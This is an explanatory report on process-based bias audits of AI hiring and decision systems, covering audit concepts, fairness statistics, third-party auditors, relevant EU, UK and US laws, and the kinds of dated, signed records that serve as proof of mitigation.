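# Process-based AI bias audits: proving that mitigation steps were taken, and the role of third-party auditors

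## What is a process-based bias audit?

In a process-based bias audit, an auditor examines whether an organisation looked for bias in an AI system and acted on what it found. Bias here means an unfair difference in how the system treats groups of people. The auditor relies mostly on documents, such as test reports, meeting minutes, logs of changes to the system, and written reasons for keeping or dropping a feature, but also interviews staff and observes their work. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the research, attributes the demand for AI audits of all kinds to governments that want a way to enforce new rules and companies that want to catch technical faults and protect their reputations. In 2021, New York City enacted a law that bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent, independent bias audit.

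Suppose a retailer has 200 applicants for a management traineeship, 100 men and 100 women. Software scores each résumé and passes the applicants above a cut-off score to a recruiter. An outsider might ask whether the retailer ever looked for bias in this software and did anything about it. Answering that requires reading the retailer's files and talking to its staff. The outsider might also ask whether the software's decisions differ between men and women, which requires counting how many of each it passed to the recruiter.

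A process audit examines whether an organisation took specified steps, using records, interviews and observation. An outcome test measures how an AI system's decisions or errors differ between groups of people. An organisation can do well on one and poorly on the other. A retailer may have tested its hiring software, found a gap, retrained the model and documented all of it, yet the software may still pass fewer women than men to the recruiter. Another retailer may have equal rates by luck without ever having tested for a gap.

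Process audits and outcome tests are sometimes confused because they overlap. Testing for differences between groups is one of the steps a careful company takes, so a process auditor will often find an outcome test among the records. If the retailer's files hold a spreadsheet of pass rates from March, the process auditor checks who made it, what data they used, and what the company did next. An auditor who instead calculates the rates from this month's decisions is running an outcome test.

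Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine a case that shows how outcome testing and process review can fit together. A regional insurer sets premiums with an AI system, and customers in some parts of town complain about high prices. The auditor submits test applications and confirms that those districts consistently get higher quotes. This outcome test doesn't reveal the cause, which the auditor finds only after examining the insurer's systems and development practices. The model relies on old data from a time when those districts had unusually many young drivers, and so more accidents.

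### Audit and assurance

Researchers distinguish conduct from results in slightly different ways. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties and capabilities of an AI system, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance structures and quality management system. A quality management system is a firm's standing arrangements for training staff, assembling data, testing products and monitoring them in use. An outcome test is one kind of technology-oriented audit; others could examine accuracy or privacy. A process-based bias audit is likewise narrower than Mökander's process-oriented category, because it covers only what a firm did about bias, often in one particular system.

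Outcome testing owes much to field experiments in social science. In a well-known example that Mökander recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Process auditing is closer to accounting and workplace safety inspection, where an auditor checks that a business follows its own policies and the law. Experimenters can often test a system from outside without the provider's permission, while process auditors need access to the provider's files but can then look for the source of a problem, such as unrepresentative training data or poor testing.

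Researchers do not agree on what to call these audits. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for an examination of outcomes, usually done after a system is in use to find what is wrong with it. They use "assurance" for a broader, more constructive evaluation of both process and outcomes throughout the system's life. Under these definitions, a process audit is part of assurance rather than a kind of audit. They acknowledge that other researchers have used "audit" for much the same broad evaluation, but they chose "assurance" because "audit" has connotations of punishment and compliance.

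Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, use "assurance" more as accountants do. For them, it is the degree of confidence that an auditor's opinion is meant to give outsiders such as regulators, investors and the public. It can be higher or lower depending on how much the auditor checked. This sense is more useful for comparing audits because it separates the auditor's work from the confidence that work deserves. A company may use "AI assurance" in another sense in its brochure, so readers still need to check which one the company means.

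An audit needs a baseline to measure against, and Mökander lists laws, technical standards and an organisation's own policies as possible ones. The auditor turns the baseline into audit criteria, which are written conditions that the auditor can judge met or not met from the evidence. An auditor could use "The company compared pass rates for men and women before it launched the software" as a criterion, but not "The company took fairness seriously", because two competent auditors could read the same files and disagree about whether it was met. Lam and colleagues use the term "criterion audit" when the criteria are public and derive from a law or standard, and an independent auditor states an opinion based on them.

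The audit also needs evidence to examine. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, and ties it to documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The paper distinguishes this from explainability, which is whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. An auditor who can't explain why a neural network gave one résumé a low score may still be able to establish that the retailer tested the network for a gap between men and women, when it did so and what it found.

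### Where mitigation can happen

A process auditor looks for bias mitigation, which is any step meant to reduce unfair differences between groups. A company can take these steps at several points between collecting the data and making the decision.

The earliest place to reduce bias is the training data. If the retailer trained its software on the résumés of past trainees who were nearly all men, the software may have learned to favour whatever those men's résumés have in common. The retailer can add more résumés from successful women, or give the existing ones more weight. During training, a model normally learns by reducing its prediction errors. Developers can add a penalty that grows with the gap between men's and women's average scores, which narrows the gap but makes the model slightly less accurate.

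After the model is trained, the retailer can still change how it uses the outputs. The textbook method is to set a separate cut-off score for each group, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers from doing this in employment tests on the basis of race or sex, among other characteristics. They can lower the cut-off for everybody if the higher one screens out many women without picking better trainees. Finally, the retailer can change how recruiters use the scores. A recruiter who sees a low score first will probably read the résumé less generously, so the retailer might hide the score until the recruiter has written down a judgement.

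The type of mitigation a company chose affects how much an auditor can learn from records alone and how much interviews and observation have to add. A change to the training objective is recorded in code and in a dated version of the model. A rule about when recruiters may see a score appears in a training manual, which is poor evidence of what recruiters do in practice.

A company can also take a mitigation step without solving the problem. Farley and Lansang describe the résumé-screening system that Amazon abandoned after an internal review in 2015 found that it discriminated against women. Amazon's engineers had edited the software to make it neutral towards particular terms, but according to the Reuters report they rely on, the software could still find other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. A process auditor could have confirmed from the records that the edit was made, but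 finding out whether it worked would have required a measurement.

### Measuring a difference between groups

The simplest measurement starts with the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. If the retailer's software passes 60 of the 100 men and 42 of the 100 women, the selection rates are 60% and 42%.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Men are the most selected group here, so their ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. If there were five ethnic groups instead of two sexes, the auditor would divide each group's rate by the highest of the five.

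A long-standing US guideline, the four-fifths threshold, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a reason for scrutiny. The retailer's ratio of 0.70 is below the threshold. To reach it with the men's rate unchanged, the software would have to pass 48 women. The ratio can indicate adverse impact, which US law also calls disparate impact: a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. But the threshold is a rule of thumb with well-known weaknesses, and a ratio on either side of it does not settle whether an employer broke the law. An employer can still defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

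The impact ratio takes no account of the number of applicants, and small numbers produce large gaps by chance. Statisticians deal with this by asking how surprising the gap would be if the software really selected men and women at the same underlying rate. The usual two-sample test divides the observed difference by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

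In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. The retailer's software passed 102 of 200 applicants, so p is 0.51. The difference between the rates is 0.18, the denominator is about 0.071, and z is about 2.5. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A gap as large as the retailer's would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

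If the software instead passes 30 of 50 men and 21 of 50 women, half the earlier numbers, the impact ratio is still 0.70, but z drops to 1.8 and the result is no longer significant. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Auditors often report both figures because the ratio measures the size of the gap and the test measures how easily chance could have produced it, though neither explains why the gap exists.

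Outcome tests can compare error rates as well as selection rates. In a 2018 study that Mökander cites, Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were far more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. The retailer could similarly compare the rates at which the software rejects women and men who would have made good trainees. This is harder because the retailer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

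The official standing of the four-fifths threshold is changing. The threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, the law firm NT Lakis reported, the Justice Department concluded in a legal opinion that the guidelines' treatment of disparate impact is inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The firm also reported that the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review had earlier noted that, by the EEOC's own description, the plan would not affect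 how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate an impact ratio without an official threshold, though an auditee with a ratio of 0.70 may now feel less pressure to explain it.

### Who does the auditing

The organisation under audit is the auditee, and auditors differ mainly in how closely they are tied to it. Internal auditors are its employees. They know the system, can easily talk to the people who built it, and pose little threat to trade secrets. But as Farley and Lansang point out, a company free to set its own standards can choose ones its system already meets, and can keep a bad result to itself. The Amazon review shows internal auditing close to its best, since it stopped a discriminatory system, but outsiders could not know what standard the reviewers had applied.

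In a cooperative audit, an outside team works with the company but without firm safeguards against conflicts of interest. Lam and colleagues call such audits "collaborative" and class evaluations by outside contractors without such safeguards as a form of self-assessment, alongside the work of internal auditors. A reader of the team's report has little way to tell whether the company influenced it, even if the team is made up of university researchers with reputations to protect.

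A third-party auditor is outside both the auditee and its customer relationships, and has no stake in the result beyond the audit fee. Financial auditing has long made the same awkward exception for fees. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit under rigorous safeguards.

The term "third-party" is also used inconsistently. Farley and Lansang call hired outsiders "external auditors" and reserve "third-party" for researchers who investigate a company without its knowledge or approval. Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include an auditor from another department of the same company.

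Uninvited researchers have produced some of the best-known findings about biased systems, but nearly all of their work is outcome testing. They can send inputs to a system and record its outputs, but they can't read the company's minutes or interview its engineers. Even outcome testing depends on the company tolerating it. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying their data collection broke its terms of service. A process audit by an uninvited outsider is close to impossible unless somebody leaks the files or a court orders the company to produce them.

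An audit also differs from an impact assessment, although companies sometimes use the terms interchangeably. An impact assessment is usually an internal exercise with an open-ended result, such as a ranked list of the ways a system might harm people. Lam and colleagues argue that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that readers can act on it. The retailer's impact assessment might warn that the software could penalise applicants who took time off to raise children. The process auditor would check whether the retailer did this assessment before launch and whether anybody followed up the warning.

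### The parallel in financial auditing

Accountants have made a similar distinction for decades. A company produces its accounts under internal controls, the routines meant to keep errors and fraud out of the books. For example, it might require a second signature on every payment above £10,000. To test that control, an auditor checks a sample of large payments for the signatures. To test the figures themselves, the auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance or counts the stock in the warehouse.

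The retailer might similarly require that someone compare the pass rates of men and women, and that a manager sign the comparison, before any new version of its résumé software goes live. A process auditor picks several versions and checks whether each has a signed comparison, whereas an outcome tester calculates the pass rates from the software's decisions.

According to Mökander's history, audits originally verified past transactions against a fixed baseline, and began assessing an organisation's processes and risks in the 1980s. Good controls let a financial auditor do less direct checking, but international auditing standards still require some direct testing of every material balance, however sound the controls appear. An accountant who tested only the controls could report on them but could not give an opinion on the accounts. Similarly, an auditor who has examined only the retailer's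 procedures can give an opinion on those procedures, but has no basis for judging whether the software treats men and women alike.

The analogy with finance has a limit, and Mökander warns in general terms against carrying over assumptions from finance uncritically. A bank can confirm the correct balance of an account, but nobody can confirm the correct selection rate for women applying to be trainee managers, because that rate depends on who applied, what the job requires and which differences between groups the law or the public will accept.

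## Which laws require proof that bias was addressed?

Several governments have told organisations to look for bias themselves, act on what they find and keep records. A law could instead set a maximum gap between men's and women's selection rates for hiring software, but the same figure would have to suit trainee managers, surgeons and warehouse staff, and an employer could meet it by passing extra women until the gap was small enough. Prescribing a technical fix is no easier, because the right fix depends on the data and the model.

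Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, analysed this approach in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. A regulator can set a result, such as a limit on chimney emissions (performance-based regulation), or prescribe equipment, such as a particular filter (technology-based regulation). Under management-based regulation, the firm must make its own plan for reaching a public goal. A US meat plant, for example, must identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record its readings. Inspectors can't test every product, and plants differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all.

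Process-based rules work best where firms vary widely and regulators have trouble measuring results. Both conditions apply to AI bias. A résumé screener and a mortgage model have little in common, the company that built each one knows far more about it than regulators do, and wrongful rejections are hard to count.

Coglianese and Lazer identify ambiguity about what counts as "good management" as the main weakness. A law can require "appropriate" steps against bias, but somebody has to decide whether one test on 200 old résumés was appropriate. Planning can also become an end in itself. A 1989 Massachusetts law required factories to draw up plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans.

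Some laws require companies to take steps against bias and document them, so a company can break the law even if its system treats everybody alike. Other laws give a company a defence if it can show that it took such steps. A court may also consider the records as evidence when no law required the company to keep them.

### Records as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the most detailed duties. They fall mainly on the provider of a "high-risk" system, meaning the company that develops it or has it developed under its own name. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. Our retailer trained its own résumé software, so in the EU it would be a provider.

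Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It must then take measures against those risks, test the product against metrics chosen beforehand, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Article 10, which covers data, comes closest to a direct duty to mitigate bias. The provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. If nearly all the retailer's past trainees were men, it would have to identify and address this. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a provider could follow Article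 10 and still have an impact ratio of 0.70.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale. An annex specifies the contents, which include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures and a statement of who is accountable for what. Providers must keep the documents for ten years after they put the system on the market.

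Most providers will check their own compliance. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a hiring, credit or education system verifies its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and signs a declaration of conformity. No third party has to review the files before the system goes on sale.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception among the listed uses. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied official technical standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. AI in products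 covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys, follows the assessment rules for those products, which sometimes require an outside body. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, but for now providers of hiring systems assess themselves.

Public authorities can still demand the documents after the sale. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has infringed fundamental rights, an equality body can ask the market regulator to organise a test. A provider that fails to meet its duties also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

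None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law passed in 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Older papers give the original starting date for most of the duties, August 2026.

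British law already imposes a much shorter process duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination in everything they do. An authority can meet this duty and still make a decision that leaves one group worse off, provided it considered the effect properly and in time. If it didn't, it has broken the duty even if nobody was discriminated against.

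The leading case on AI is *Bridges v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. The police had used cameras and software to compare the faces of passers-by in Cardiff with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that they had not considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. The court had no clear evidence of such bias, but it ruled against the police on this point because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free from unacceptable racial or sex bias.

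The police pointed out that an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. They also had a statement from the manufacturer that its training data was balanced between men and women and covered many ethnicities. The court accepted neither as a substitute for checking. The manufacturer would not disclose its data for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but a public authority cannot hand its equality duty to a supplier. The police could not rely on their own count of false alerts either, because the system deleted the faces of people who matched nobody on the watchlist. The police therefore did not know how many women or black people it had scanned, and could not calculate error rates for them.

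The judges justified enforcing a duty that concerns only process by saying that careful procedures tend to produce better decisions and make public bodies answerable whatever they decide. The ruling also led South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police to commission tests from the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023 that error rates did not differ significantly between ethnic groups at the software's recommended setting. At a more permissive setting, the software wrongly flagged black people significantly more often. The equality duty does not bind private retailers, but companies that sell software to British police forces can now expect questions about bias.

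California's privacy law also requires some private companies to write down their risks. Regulations from the state's privacy agency, in effect since January 2026, require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including decisions on hiring, lending and housing. The requirement covers technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. The retailer's software would probably qualify, since it rejects applicants without a recruiter ever seeing them.

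The assessment must describe the purpose, the personal data, the benefits, the harms to consumers and the safeguards. Unlawful discrimination is one of the harms a business may consider, but the regulations prescribe no bias test. For activities already under way, businesses have until the end of 2027 to finish the assessment. In 2028 they must begin sending the agency summary information, with an executive's attestation that they did the assessment. The agency can ask for the full report, but no independent auditor has to check it, although the same package of regulations requires independent cybersecurity audits at some businesses.

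### Records as a defence

Colorado went further than any other US state, then reversed course. Its Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers (organisations that use a system to make decisions, whoever built it) of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. "Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, where courts decide its meaning case by case. The act gave companies more certainty by listing what they had to do.

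A deployer had to run a risk management programme, and a published framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST, served as a guide to what was reasonable. The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination and describe the steps taken to mitigate it. A company that met all the act's requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so if the attorney general sued, the attorney general would have to prove that it had not.

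The act also let a company defend itself by showing that it had discovered and cured a violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, provided that it also followed a recognised risk framework. Its main evidence would have been the dated test report and the record of the repair. The act did not require an independent auditor, although a company could pay a contractor to write the impact assessment.

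Supporters of the 2024 act argued that people rarely know when an algorithm has treated them unfairly. They said the duty to look for a pattern should fall on the employer, who can see thousands of decisions, because a rejected applicant sees only one. Businesses objected that the risk management and impact assessment duties were too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but shared some of their doubts. He told legislators that discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent, and he worried about the burden on the industry.

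The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and a federal lawsuit followed. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while the replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the act's duties before any company had to perform them, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

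The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly requires companies to inform people about automated decisions. A company must give notice when it uses automated technology to influence an important decision. If the result is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for corrections to inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, a review by a human with the authority to change the decision. The new act has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado no longer requires companies to have a risk programme or complete annual impact assessments.

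For at least three years after each decision, deployers must still keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. These may include version numbers, change logs and "documentation of material mitigation changes". Developers must keep similar records of versions and updates for three years, and tell deployers about changes to risk mitigation. An auditor could use these files to establish which version rejected an applicant and what the developer had changed since the previous one. But a company that never tested for bias would not violate the new act just by lacking a test report.

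The new act also drops the presumption. It twice states that complying with it is no defence to a claim under another law, and Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies to decisions that software influences. In those cases the court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility, and a contract generally cannot shift one company's liability to the other. Both therefore have a reason to keep good records even without a duty to test, because each will want to show what it knew and did.

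Enforcement looks modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own requirements, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and less than half of a full-time post for the first year. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a pending challenge from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

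Colorado insurers must still show what steps they take against bias. A 2021 statute bars them from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly. It provides for rules requiring them to maintain a framework for detecting such discrimination, report what they did about it, and have an officer attest to the framework. The new act treats insurers subject to that statute as compliant in their insurance business.

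### Records as evidence

California's employment regulations don't require employers to test automated hiring tools for bias, but make it risky not to. The state's Civil Rights Council amended its rules to cover these tools from October 2025. An employer may not use a tool that discriminates unlawfully. If somebody sues, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the defence. The quality of the testing is also relevant, as are how recent and broad it was, what it found and how the employer responded.

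A test report is therefore not guaranteed to protect an employer. Suppose the retailer found an impact ratio of 0.70 in March, discussed it in April and changed nothing. An applicant's lawyer could use the minutes of that discussion against the retailer. If the retailer had instead found the cause, retrained the model and tested it again, records of that work would help its defence. Employers must keep their automated-decision data for four years, so a claimant may be able to check a favourable report against the actual decisions.

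Federal law also makes similar evidence relevant, through the disparate-impact rule. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither predicted performance. The requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and the court held that they were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991.

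A claim has three stages. The worker must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact, usually with statistics like those from an outcome test. The employer can then raise the defence of business necessity. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) explains that even if this defence succeeds, the worker can win by showing that a different practice would have met the employer's needs without the same harm. The retailer's records matter most at the second and third stages, because they can show why it chose its cut-off score and which alternatives it tried.

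### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments. Its stated reasoning is that employers can avoid liability for unequal results only by considering race, which the administration regards as discrimination in itself. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* objected that the order pushed agencies to try to end court orders that victims of discrimination had already won.

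The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued the opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* in June 2026. The office called the EEOC's reading of Title VII unconstitutional because it allowed liability for unequal effects alone. In the office's view, disparate impact is only a way to uncover practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

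The opinion relies heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters scored higher than others, then discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The court held that discarding them was itself discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Office of Legal Counsel sees the case as an example of a general pressure on employers to manage their numbers by race. Defenders of disparate-impact law can answer that the court left the rule in place and ruled only against an employer that had acted without enough evidence.

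Neither the executive order nor the opinion repeals anything Congress enacted. The opinion lacks the force of a court ruling, CBS News reported, though it will probably make claims that go through the EEOC harder to win. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under federal and state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). State laws may also be challenged, because the 2025 order told the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides some state rules, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* noted. For now, employers face less risk of federal enforcement but about the same risk of private lawsuits.

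The retreat weakens outcome statistics the most, because federal enforcers no longer treat a gap between groups as enough for a case. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts them as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, but the government is also collecting fewer of them. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, argued that the reports encouraged employers to discriminate and that investigators could still subpoena data. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, said discrimination would be harder to prove without the data. The reports covered whole workforces, so they could not have isolated the effect of one hiring tool, but they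 helped investigators decide where to look.

Validation studies, which test whether a selection procedure predicts or measures job performance, also carry less weight with federal officials. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines made validation the main way to defend a procedure with an adverse impact, and listed between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called this burden unlawful. It would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and find against an employer only if the practice had no plausible connection to the job. Judges in private lawsuits need not accept that standard, so an employer that stops validating its software could lose in court if they reject it.

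Records of the alternatives that a company considered may even become more useful. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an employer looks suspicious if it refuses an option that works equally well, costs no more and has a smaller racial effect. The office would infer a legitimate reason if the employer refused an option because it was less accurate or more expensive. If the retailer tested a second model that narrowed the gap but picked worse trainees, a dated comparison of the two would help it under either reading of the law. The comparison would help the person suing if the second model was just as good.

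Records of mitigation create the most difficulty for companies. Under most of the laws above, proof that a company changed its software to reduce a racial gap has counted in its favour. But the Office of Legal Counsel takes the view that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The EEOC has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had protected some employers that analysed their own practices, found an adverse impact and took reasonable steps to correct it. Employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Soon after the June opinion, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion complicated employers' decisions about whether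 to keep testing for unintentional bias.

The wording and timing of a record therefore matter more than they used to. If the retailer writes "removed years of unbroken employment: does not predict performance" in its log, it gives a business reason that would hold even if nobody had measured a gap. An entry such as "adjusted scores to bring women up to 48 passes" could become evidence for a man who did not pass. The Supreme Court said in *Ricci*, however, that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A company that checks its software before scoring any real applicants therefore faces less legal risk than one that changes the results afterwards, and it will need dated records to show when it acted.

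## What records count as proof?

The retailer's file might contain this entry about a bias test on its résumé software: "Model checked for fairness. No significant concerns." A reader can't tell who ran the check, when, on which version, or how large a gap would have been a concern. A better entry would be: "12 March. Version 1.2, 200 past résumés. Passed 60 of 100 men, 42 of 100 women. Impact ratio 0.70; our minimum is 0.80. Launch postponed. Script and data in folder 31. Signed: A. Rao, analyst; J. Mills, head of recruitment." The result in the second entry is worse, but the entry is much stronger proof that the retailer looked for bias and acted on what it found.

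The date of a record matters because people who write up a test after a complaint may describe what they wish they had done. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) recommend that specialists summarise their technical work as they do it, and that organisations keep even unfinished records from particular milestones. They add that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. Their advice is about public documentation, but it applies equally to internal files.

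The version number matters because a test of version 1.2 is no evidence about version 1.3. In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell asks whether each version has a date, a history and a record of its training settings. She wrote the checklist for the EU's data protection board in 2023, but it isn't the board's official position. She also asks for a digital signature over the whole package, which is a code computed from the files with a secret key. The signature stops matching if anyone later alters a file, but it can't show that the contents were true when they were signed.

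With the script and data, someone else can rerun the test and check whether they also get 60 and 42. The analyst signs to vouch for the numbers, but analysts usually can't delay a launch. The head of recruitment can, so her signature shows that someone who could have stopped the release knew about the gap.

### From design to launch

The file should begin with what the software is for and whom it could harm. In January, before anyone has built a model, the retailer writes that the software will screen applicants for the management traineeship and that recruiters will see only those who pass. The retailer also lists the groups most at risk, including women, older applicants, people who took time off to raise children and people writing in a second language. If the retailer later uses the software to choose warehouse supervisors, the January entry will show that nobody assessed it for that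 job.

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, requires a similar record. An organisation must document the conditions under which it will evaluate a system for bias, such as the groups, languages and places involved. It must also consider at-risk groups whose members the data do not identify.

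The next record covers the training data. A weak entry would be "Data reviewed for quality and diversity." A strong one would be "1,140 trainee résumés, 2016–2024: 1,003 men, 137 women. 'Successful' means a rating of 4 or 5 from the store manager. Nothing on applicants we turned down." In the strong entry, the retailer discloses that it has few examples of women, relies on managers' opinions, and has no data on the people it rejected. ISO/IEC requires organisations to document where their data came from and how they selected and labelled it. Where relevant, they must also record what is missing for each group and consider whether a label, such as a manager's rating, is a proxy for something that can't be observed directly.

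The specification also requires a written rationale for the choice of input features. Somebody at the retailer may have proposed "years of unbroken employment" because the best managers tend to have long careers. Writing that reason down gives a colleague the chance to object that the feature also penalises mothers. If the retailer bought part of the software, its supplier must disclose what could affect bias, or state and justify what it is withholding. The retailer should also keep any refusal from the supplier as proof that it asked for the information.

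The retailer then has to choose how to measure fairness, and record why, before it sees any results. Otherwise it could pick whichever measure makes the software look fairest. For example, if men score 61 on average and women 58, the gap looks small, but with a cut-off of 60 the software may still pass far more men. The retailer's entry from February reads: "Impact ratio at the cut-off, minimum 0.80. Error rates not used: no results for rejected applicants."

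*What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) recommends starting with simple measures like this one. Hall's law firm audits AI systems, and in his experience newer measures are harder to explain and lack agreed thresholds, which can cause delays and lose the interest of the people who need to act.

ISO/IEC likewise requires organisations to set their tolerances before the evaluation, justify them, and express any limits on outputs as numbers. But the required tolerances are for "functional correctness", meaning how reliably a system gives the right result. Software can be equally accurate for men and women and still pass fewer women, so a company could apparently meet this requirement without setting a limit on differences in selection rates.

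After the March test, the analysts remove unbroken employment and retrain the model. Version 1.3 passes 58 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women, which raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.86. The file needs both results, from the same résumés with the same cut-off, because a different set of applicants could have produced the improvement. It also needs a test on résumés the analysts did not use to find the fix, because if they try enough changes on the same 200 résumés, one will eventually give a good ratio by luck. The entry should include the raw counts so that a reader can judge the role of chance.

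The last draft of ISO/IEC (2024) before publication required test data separate from the training data, and tests of the whole system as well as the model. A test of the model alone would not show whether recruiters trust the scores too much, or whether the screen layout steers them towards certain applicants.

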